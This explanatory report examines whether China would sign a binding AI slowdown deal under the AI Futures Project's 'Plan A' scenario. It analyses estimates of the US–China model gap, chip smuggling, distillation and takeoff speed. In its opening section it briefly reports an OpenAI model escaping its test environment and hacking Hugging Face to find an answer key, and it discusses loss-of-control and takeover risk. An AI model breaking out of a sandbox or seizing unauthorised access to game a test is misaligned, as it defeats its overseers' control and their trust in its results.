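# Would China accept a binding AI agreement to avoid being left behind?

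## The proposed deal and the argument that China would accept it

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and several proposals for making the technology safer depend on their governments slowing its development together. Anyone making such a proposal has to explain why China would sign. A common answer is that China is behind, and its leaders would rather accept binding limits on both countries than come second, because China could no longer protect its own interests if the United States reached vastly more capable AI first. Unlike a dialogue or a joint declaration, a binding agreement has obligations that each side can check, and a country that breaks them faces consequences.

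The most detailed argument that China would accept comes from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In July 2026 it published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the two governments strike such a deal in 2029.

### Basic terms

The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Compute is the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Forecasters usually express the gap between two countries in months. If a Chinese model matches an American one that appeared eight months earlier, China is eight months behind.

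Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told the American law and national security publication Lawfare in August 2026 that superintelligence would also be faster and cheaper. No such system exists yet, but the leading companies say they are trying to build one.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last, which affects how much a lag of a few months would matter. AI systems already write much of the code at the leading laboratories. If they came to do all of the research as well, each generation could speed up work on the next. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a long guide to the scenario and its supplements, gives the schedule that the AI Futures Project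 expects from an unrestrained race. Automated coders make AI research five times faster than today in early 2030. Research is 25 times faster by the middle of that year and 10,000 times faster in early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. A country eight months behind on that schedule would be at roughly the mid-2030 stage when its rival reached superintelligence. If the same progress took thirty years, an eight-month lag would hardly matter.

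Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them. In a small real example from July 2026, an OpenAI model exploited unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the same month, Kokotajlo says loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues.

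### Plan A

Six people wrote the scenario. Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, and Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas. The organisation's previous scenario, "AI 2027", was a forecast. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the new one as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen described the aim as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

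The turning point in the story comes in 2029, after AI has dominated the 2028 American election. The new president declares that the race must end and proposes international cooperation, and China agrees. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, the two countries send inspectors to each other, and new training runs stop while existing models continue to serve customers. By the end of the year, most other countries have joined the group, which is called the Consortium.

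From 2030 the Consortium works by four principles. It gains time by forbidding the rapid burst of progress that would follow if AI automated its own research. It makes research transparent by having companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. It spreads AI broadly, so that many companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. And it keeps progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the data centres built under it stop working. This is meant to keep those years of building from making a resumed race faster than the one the deal stopped. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times more compute makes AI research about three times faster.

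By publishing the research, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, the recipes for making AI, but not its lead in compute. Kokotajlo says that the scenario locks in an American advantage in compute, and Hamamoto reports that the United States would have 35 per cent of compute and robots, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. If China signed, it would have models as good as America's but considerably fewer chips to run them on.

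Plan A's authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Hamamoto, working from one of the scenario's supplements in October 2026, reports a range of 3–15 per cent across five of the authors. The same five give 25–50 per cent to "Plan D", in which American companies simply race. Two other plans fall between these, one in which the leading American laboratory uses part of its lead to work on safety, and a harsher one in which Washington sabotages China's AI programme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, also proposes a deal, which would halt dangerous advances altogether until development can go ahead safely.

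### Why Beijing is supposed to say yes

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that America makes wise choices in the scenario by stipulation. Everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. China's acceptance is therefore a prediction that can be judged on its plausibility, even though Plan A as a whole is a recommendation.

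Alexander summarises the authors' reasons for thinking China would accept. Chinese leaders would share many of the Americans' worries: AI is moving too fast, it is disrupting society, and nobody can rule out catastrophe. They would also worry that they are losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". In the scenario, the United States has a significant lead in capabilities by 2029 and a compute advantage that will widen it, and falling behind becomes more frightening as AI grows stronger.

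Either of these reasons could hold without the other. A government that feared losing control of AI would have reason to want limits even if it were level with its rival or ahead. If it feared only defeat, it would want limits only while it expected to lose.

Kokotajlo concedes that neither reason does much to persuade Beijing at present. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse as long as they believe both things. He thinks more incidents like the one at Hugging Face might persuade them that the danger is real. Failing that, they might realise that America's compute will keep it ahead, that superintelligence is only years away, and that even six months in which the United States had it and China did not would be intolerable. He also thinks the offer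 should attract China because the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he considers a serious concession.

The argument is that China will want a deal if its leaders change their minds, and that two things might change them. This is a more modest claim than that China will want a deal because it is losing.

### The objection

The sharpest challenge to this reasoning is the July 2026 post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, whose second section argues that China will probably see the deal as unnecessary.

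The critic grants that the United States has perhaps an eight-month lead in model quality. (Kokotajlo told Lawfare it was about six months, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also measured it.) But the critic is unsure whether that lead will grow or shrink, and whether takeoff will be fast enough for eight months to bring dominance across the board. Even if the lead holds and would bring dominance, Chinese leaders might not realise this in advance.

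These doubts rest on a picture of China as a rising and confident power. The post lists many areas where China already leads, including electric cars, batteries, solar panels, rare earths, drones, transformers, power plants, industrial and humanoid robots, machine tools and older-generation chips. It lists the United States as ahead in AI models, launches to orbit and commercial jets. The critic argues that a government in China's position would need to change its outlook very quickly to conclude that only one of the most invasive agreements in history could save it from obsolescence, meaning the loss of its power to protect its interests because others have outclassed its economy and army.

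The list provides little evidence about whether the American lead in AI will last, and if superintelligence did arrive within a year of research being automated, a lead in batteries might not help much. But the list does show why an official in Beijing could look at the evidence honestly and not feel behind.

The critic's last complaint is about how the authors expect that official to come to agree. As the critic reads them, they assume that China's beliefs about AI will converge on theirs because they think theirs are true. The critic says that "AI 2027" relied on a similar convergence and that its predictions about this turned out worse than the critic's own. There is a theory about whether two governments with different information and different stakes should converge at all, but the complaint depends only on the weaker point that being right about AI doesn't make Beijing agree in time.

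The critic claims to be "somewhat unsure" about each step but never says that China would refuse. The objection is a reason to be less confident that China would consent, and the authors had not claimed much confidence to begin with.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo conceded much of the criticism in the comments. If China catches up, or fails to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, he wrote, that "significantly undermines our argument" for why it would want a deal. But it would also make it more plausible that the United States would want one, since whoever is falling behind generally has more reason to deal than whoever is ahead. He suspected that he and the critic didn't differ much on whether China would catch up, and the critic agreed.

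The reply works for only one of the two cases it covers. If China catches up, Washington can no longer count on winning, so a deal that looked like a concession to a rival starts to look like protection against losing. If China stays behind and doesn't see the danger, Washington still has its lead and no new reason to bargain, while Beijing has no reason to bargain at all. Kokotajlo's general rule doesn't help in this second case, because the party that is falling behind doesn't know it.

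Even in the first case the gain is partial, because both governments must agree, and the change that makes Washington more willing to sign makes Beijing less willing. Parity could still produce an agreement if both sides feared losing control of AI, or feared a war over who develops advanced AI first. But fear of being left behind would then no longer be China's reason for agreeing.

### Five premises

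The dispute is easier to assess as a list. For fear of obsolescence to bring China into a binding deal, five things have to be true:

1. The American lead lasts until the time when the two governments would negotiate.
2. AI advances fast enough to turn a lead of months into dominance.
3. Beijing sees this in time to act on it.
4. Beijing prefers the deal on offer to its other options.
5. Washington offers terms that Beijing can take.

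The critic's three doubts cover the first three premises. In discussing the lead, both sides pass quickly over the fact that a country can be close behind in one respect and far behind in another. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a policy essay by Anthropic, a leading American developer, says that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence while democracies hold a substantial lead in compute. The first premise depends largely on whether the gap in models follows the gap in chips.

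The fourth premise, from elsewhere in the same post, is that agreeing that one is in danger does not mean agreeing to a particular remedy. In the scenario, a dispute in 2031 over whether a Chinese company's research is safe ends with the American president and Xi Jinping threatening each other by telephone until Xi gives way. The critic finds no procedure in Plan A for settling such disputes short of the two countries disabling each other's data centres. In the comments, the critic adds that a senior official in Beijing would be trading a diffuse, uncertain risk from AI for the concrete, definite risk of placing the economy at a rival's mercy. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's system is poorly suited to independent auditing, truthful disclosure of military work and outside limits on the Party's discretion, all of which the plan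 needs.

Beijing could also wait. The AI Futures Project has since come to think that the United States might do well to regulate its own companies first and invite China to match it later. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this would make a deal more likely. Part of the reasoning is that Chinese progress depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That may be right, but if Washington slows down before anyone signs, Beijing gets some of the relief that the deal was supposed to offer.

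The concession from Washington that Kokotajlo thinks would attract China is the kind that Anthropic's essay warns against. The essay says the task now is largely to avoid squandering the American advantage. However, in late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Kokotajlo says that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the letter, though a company could favour pacing in general and still be unwilling to hand over its algorithms.

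### Why the probabilities don't simply multiply

It's tempting to assign each premise a probability and multiply. If each had a 60 per cent chance, the product would be about 8 per cent. That calculation is valid only if the premises are independent, and they aren't. The correct version takes each probability given that the earlier premises hold:

P(all five) = P(lead lasts) × P(dominance, given the lead) × P(Beijing sees it, given both) × P(Beijing prefers the deal, given all that) × P(Washington offers terms, given all that)

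Some of the dependence between the premises helps the argument. Compute both keeps the United States ahead and speeds up research, so the lead is more likely to matter in futures where it lasts. A lead that was turning into dominance would also leave more evidence for Beijing to notice, and Beijing's preferences depend heavily on what it has noticed. To use invented numbers, suppose the lead has a 60 per cent chance of lasting, the chance of each of the next three premises rises to 80 per cent once the earlier ones hold, and Washington has a 60 per cent chance of offering acceptable terms. The chance that all five premises hold is then about 18 per cent.

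Other links in the argument work against it. A faster takeoff makes a lead worth more but gives Beijing less time to recognise it. The bigger difficulty is that, by Kokotajlo's own rule, the party in front has less reason to deal, so the United States would feel least need to make concessions in the same conditions that would frighten China into signing. If that last figure is lowered from 60 to 40 per cent, the total falls from 18 to about 12 per cent.

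The beliefs also have to last beyond the signing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the threat to destroy compute keeps the peace only while both governments believe a fast takeoff carries an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. Presidents change, and public support for a pause may fade. If China signed only because it feared losing, it would never have held that belief.

China could also sign without the first two premises being true if it came to fear loss of control over AI for its own sake, so multiplying the probabilities of the five premises does not give the chance of a deal. Kokotajlo's team has seen something like this in the hundred or so war games it has run. In a fair number of them, though not most, the American and Chinese players agree to unplug their data centres until they understand what is going on, usually after a superintelligent AI has already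 gone rogue.

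## What the eight-month gap measures and whether it will last

The argument for a deal depends on the American lead lasting until the two governments negotiate, which in Plan A means 2029. The eight-month figure comes from a US government test of one Chinese model in April 2026. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared AI models on cybersecurity. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it was about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. It scored 160, against 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March and 162 for its GPT-5.5 of April (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By then the best American models had reached 171.

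That comparison covers one field and is between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. Other measurements from 2026 range from near parity to eight months. They differ partly because they use different tests and partly because people use "the gap" to mean different things.

### Four meanings of "the gap"

The usual meaning is months of delay between comparable models.

Distance in capability is how much better the leader's best model is on some scale of ability. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A delay of eight months is therefore worth about 9 points:

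14 points a year × 8/12 of a year ≈ 9.3 points

Two models from late 2025 fit the eight-month gap well. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December, at 144.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, at 154.0. The difference of 9.4 points converts to eight months. The release dates also give a gap of about eight months, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached about 144 in late March. This agreement is partly luck, because Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141 to 147, which could move the result by two or three months either way.

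The time needed to catch up is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. It equals the distance divided by the follower's speed, whereas the delay equals the distance divided by the leader's speed. If both countries gain 14 points a year, both figures are eight months. If China gained only 10, it would need about eleven months to reach the current US level, and the United States would have advanced further by then.

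In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both figures for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 matched American models that were four to five months old. But if the trend in Chinese scores continued, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after its launch. Extending Moonshot's own trend, which is faster, reduced that to a little under nine months. These forecasts are much less certain than the four-to-five-month figure because they extend linear trends fitted to only a few models.

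The last meaning is the gap between unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, selected partners got it in April, and the public got a related model, Fable 5, in June. A comparison of public models in May would have missed Mythos Preview. Long delays before release are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Chinese developers can also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks they do less safety testing before release, which would make the real American lead about a month longer than the lead in public models.

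A government afraid of being left behind should care most about how long it needs to catch up and what its rival has not released, but outsiders cannot measure either well.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers could not easily have trained on two of the benchmarks. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

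DeepSeek V4's results depended heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
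| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |

CAISI estimated the last figure in DeepSeek's column from a subset of the tasks.

To turn such a mixture into one number, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which comes from the design of school examinations. When pupils sit papers of unequal difficulty, their average marks aren't comparable. The theory gets round this by estimating the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question at the same time, and choosing the values that best predict who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as pupils and tasks as questions. In the simple version that it uses, only the difference between a model's ability (θ) and a task's difficulty (δ) matters:

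P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability by fitting a formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving the five fields equal weight. Under this formula, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI reported ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

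In CAISI's evaluation, the American model closest to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference comes from which tests each side chose and doesn't imply that either misreported its results. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, while DeepSeek picked the benchmarks for its own report. However, CAISI's single ability score describes an uneven model badly. DeepSeek V4 equals GPT-5.5 in one mathematics contest but has less than half its score in cybersecurity.

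CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. The Decoder went further in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, interpreting CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. It contrasted the chart with an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had held fairly steady.

CAISI's earlier work can't settle the matter, because when it tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, it did not estimate the gap in months. It did find the same unevenness. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 per cent to GPT-5's 92 in one mathematics contest, but solved only 40 per cent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74 per cent.

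### Why other measurements come out smaller

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent. On the ECI, by contrast, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese delay over that period at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

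The indexes conflict partly because they count different things. The previous year's Stanford index took its comparison from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Such votes understate differences in ability. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though the small model does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

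Percentages also mislead because they depend on where the scale starts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6 per cent below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, and DeepSeek V4 scored 37 per cent below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, yet both differences correspond to about eight months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October in the state-owned China Daily, gives a gap of 3 per cent. Even the smaller figure is compatible with a lag of several months. The fall in Bloomberg's figure is more informative than its size. The gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, so Chinese models did gain ground on the tests behind that figure.

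Epoch AI and CAISI roughly agreed on the size of the capability gap but disagreed on how many months it represented. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, half of CAISI's figure. The same analysis put the gap at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had likewise found DeepSeek V4 about level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best model in its table.

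The number of points that equals a month of progress also changes. Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, well above the long-run 14. When the pace rises, a delay that stays the same in months can become a larger gap in points. Some of the increase may come from when companies happened to release their models, but it fits what the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the Chinese delay had become shorter in months while "the months are denser now".

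Estimates of the gap also depend on the date to which the delay is counted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts from one release to another. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months counted to the day of the comparison. Counted this way, the delay grows by a month every month between releases and drops when the next strong Chinese model appears. GLM-5.3 had been out since August at the latest, and counted to its release, the delay would have been about five months or less. The difference between the AISI and Epoch figures is therefore not evidence that China fell back over the summer.

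| Date | Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | China and US, ECI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford, via Business Today | China and US | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US, five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
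| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US, ECI | 4–5 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Open and closed, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

### The argument over Kimi K3

The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how opinion can change faster than these measurements. The day after the model's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of website design. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he believed the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held.

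Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, but scaling01 noticed that none of the 35 covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. On the Artificial Analysis index, which is weighted mostly toward agent tasks and short programming problems, scaling01 found Kimi K3 less than two months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but independent tests support his suspicion in at least one field.

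Those tests came a week after the release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models could get towards a working attack using 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best two American models finished it six and seven times.

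In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared Kimi K3's release with that estimate as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But the estimate was about cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 was weakest. The joint test doesn't confirm the estimate either, because it gives no figure in months.

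Kimi K3 did outperform GLM-5.2, the previous month's strongest open model, on the same test. In July the British institute declined to predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had made in April. By October GLM-5.3 had nearly matched it, coming within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

### What keeps China close

The gap is puzzlingly small. If ability closely followed compute, China would be further behind. About 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

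One explanation is that Chinese companies have access to more American chips than the US government intended when it restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total compute. Companies can also rent restricted chips abroad, because the controls cover sales but not remote access. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in South-East Asian data centres.

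Another explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese company can put huge numbers of questions to an American model and train its own on the answers, which lets it skip much of the experimenting that produced the original. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a smaller model from Alibaba on the outputs of its own R1 model. The smaller model then scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 80 per cent for R1. The smallest model DeepSeek trained this way, with under a twentieth of the parameters R1 uses at a time, scored only 29 per cent. Based on several such cases, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes compute go several times further, but not ten times. For example, if it made Chinese compute go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to two and a half times.

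Distillation has become a subject of diplomatic dispute. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. They have a point, since American developers routinely distil their own models and the practice isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters also reported that an American official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

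Companies also copy each other's methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, several others produced their own within months, some with several times less computing. But even a company that copied perfectly would remain behind, because its own training run might take three months and the leader would keep improving in that time. Distillation has a similar limit because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Copying and distillation therefore help a follower stay close but do little to help it overtake the leader, which may be why the Chinese delay has stayed at several months for years.

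### Which way the gap will move

Chips are the strongest reason to expect the gap to widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch also says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers will probably prefer Western chips for several more years. Revenue is another reason, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. And as AI takes over more of the research, whoever has more computing power can run more AI researchers, so the gap could widen even if China's disadvantage in chips stayed the same.

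American companies can also widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves or limiting them to chosen customers, so that distillers can't train on those models' outputs. Tighter enforcement would widen it more. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

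China's best advantage is electricity. An expert told TIME that the United States is less competitive in energy than in any other important input to AI. But electricity can't make up for missing chips, so this advantage will matter only if China gets many more chips. ARI's *The Weakest Link* also counts data and talent as Chinese strengths. China does produce talented AI researchers, but most who go to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

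The best evidence for a narrowing gap comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Cloutier and colleagues divided the recent history of AI into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and between five and six months to match the model that began the present era of agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer. Cloutier and colleagues say the time halves with each era, but they have only three eras to go on. The time to catch up with an earlier model also differs from the current lead. By the time an open model matched the one that began the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved further ahead, releasing a new model every 51 days on average. SemiAnalysis also still preferred Fable 5 for its daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the firm's own tests.

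American policy could decide which of these possibilities comes true, and Anthropic's essay of May 2026 describes two versions of 2028 that depend on it. If Washington stops the smuggling, closes the route through foreign data centres and suppresses distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. If it doesn't, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, because cheap Chinese models compete with its own. It also gives no calculation to support the figure of 12 to 24 months. But Epoch finds largely the same causes, and the essay's claim can be tested, because the gap should widen during 2027 if enforcement tightens.

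A lead of one to two years would require Washington to do several things that it has so far done only in part. For example, a bill to control remote access to chips passed the House by 369 to 22 in January 2026 but was still pending in the Senate in May.

A lead of several months requires much less, and it has already lasted through the releases of DeepSeek and Kimi. In April 2026, Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. It was much less sure about what would happen after that, because Chinese factories might be producing far more chips by then. That period ends between spring 2028 and spring 2029, about when the two governments would begin talks under Plan A.

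## When a lead of months becomes dominance

Suppose the United States is still several months ahead in AI in 2029. That lead would threaten China's independence only if AI advanced a great deal in those months and the United States could turn the advance into economic or military power before China caught up. Being behind needn't alarm Beijing in itself. China also trails in commercial jets, and that is not generally seen as a threat to its independence.

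### Takeoff speed and decisive advantage

Takeoff speed is the length of the takeoff period in calendar time, so measuring it requires defining when the period begins and ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project. The period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do the engineering work of machine learning without people, and ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a developer going at full speed gets from the first milestone to the second in 18 months.

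A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes overwhelming everyone else militarily as one way to gain such an advantage.

Beijing might fear something much less than US dominance. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, also considers smaller US advantages, such as being sure of winning a war but only with heavy losses, or bargaining from a stronger position without being able to dictate terms. Either could leave China unable to protect interests that it can protect now. The argument for a deal depends only on this weaker outcome, obsolescence, so it is easier to defend than the claim that whoever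 wins the race will rule the world.

Even obsolescence requires a chain of events. The United States must have better models, and those models must make research much faster, first in AI and then in fields such as weapons design. The results must then become something a government can use, such as a missile defence, a cyberattack or a much larger economy. A country with the best models could still lose its advantage at a later step.

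### What eight months would be worth

The gap in progress between two countries is the follower's delay multiplied by the leader's pace. At the pace of research before AI began to speed it up, an eight-month delay is a gap of eight months of progress. If AI made American research ten times faster and China stayed eight months behind, the gap would be eighty months of progress at the old pace, or nearly seven years. If China instead copied fast enough to cut its delay to two months, the gap would be twenty months.

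| American pace | China's delay | Progress between them, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 8 months | 8 months |
| Ten times faster | 8 months | 80 months |
| Ten times faster | 2 months | 20 months |
| Ten times faster | 24 days | 8 months |

The lead looks frightening if China always trails the United States by eight months. But if the gap in capability stays about what it is now, faster American progress speeds up China's progress too, the delay shrinks to 24 days, and the lead looks harmless.

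The 80-month gap would also take time to build up. If American research jumped to ten times its old pace overnight, and China made the same jump eight months later, the gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace, would be 17 after one month, 35 after three, and 80 after eight. If China never made the jump, the gap would keep growing.

Which assumption is more accurate depends on why China is behind. Part of its delay is the time a training run takes, which faster American research doesn't shorten. Chinese companies also can't distil models that American laboratories don't release. Both facts suggest that the length of the delay is fixed.

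Recent evidence points weakly the other way. Between late 2025 and May 2026, as progress at the frontier sped up, the gap in scores on Epoch AI's index stayed at eight or nine points while the delay halved. But the earlier figure is for one Chinese model and the later one is for open models in general, and CAISI's tests that spring did not show the delay getting shorter.

### A follower that learns from the leader

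Gan's model puts AI capability on a scale from 0, the Automated Coder, to 1, the AI that surpasses all human scientists. The leader's speed depends partly on compute, which doubles every six months. Four times the research compute makes research twice as fast, which is close to Kokotajlo's guess that ten times the compute makes it three times as fast. Speed also depends on capability, because better AI does better research. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. When the model is fitted to the AI Futures Project's 18 months for the whole scale, the leader spends about 15 months on the first half and three on the second. Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

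In a takeoff shaped like this, a fixed delay leaves the follower much further behind at the end than at the beginning. Under the equations, the leader rises from 0.29 in month 12 to 1 in month 18, a gain of 0.71 in the last six months of takeoff, compared with only 0.06 in the six months before takeoff began.

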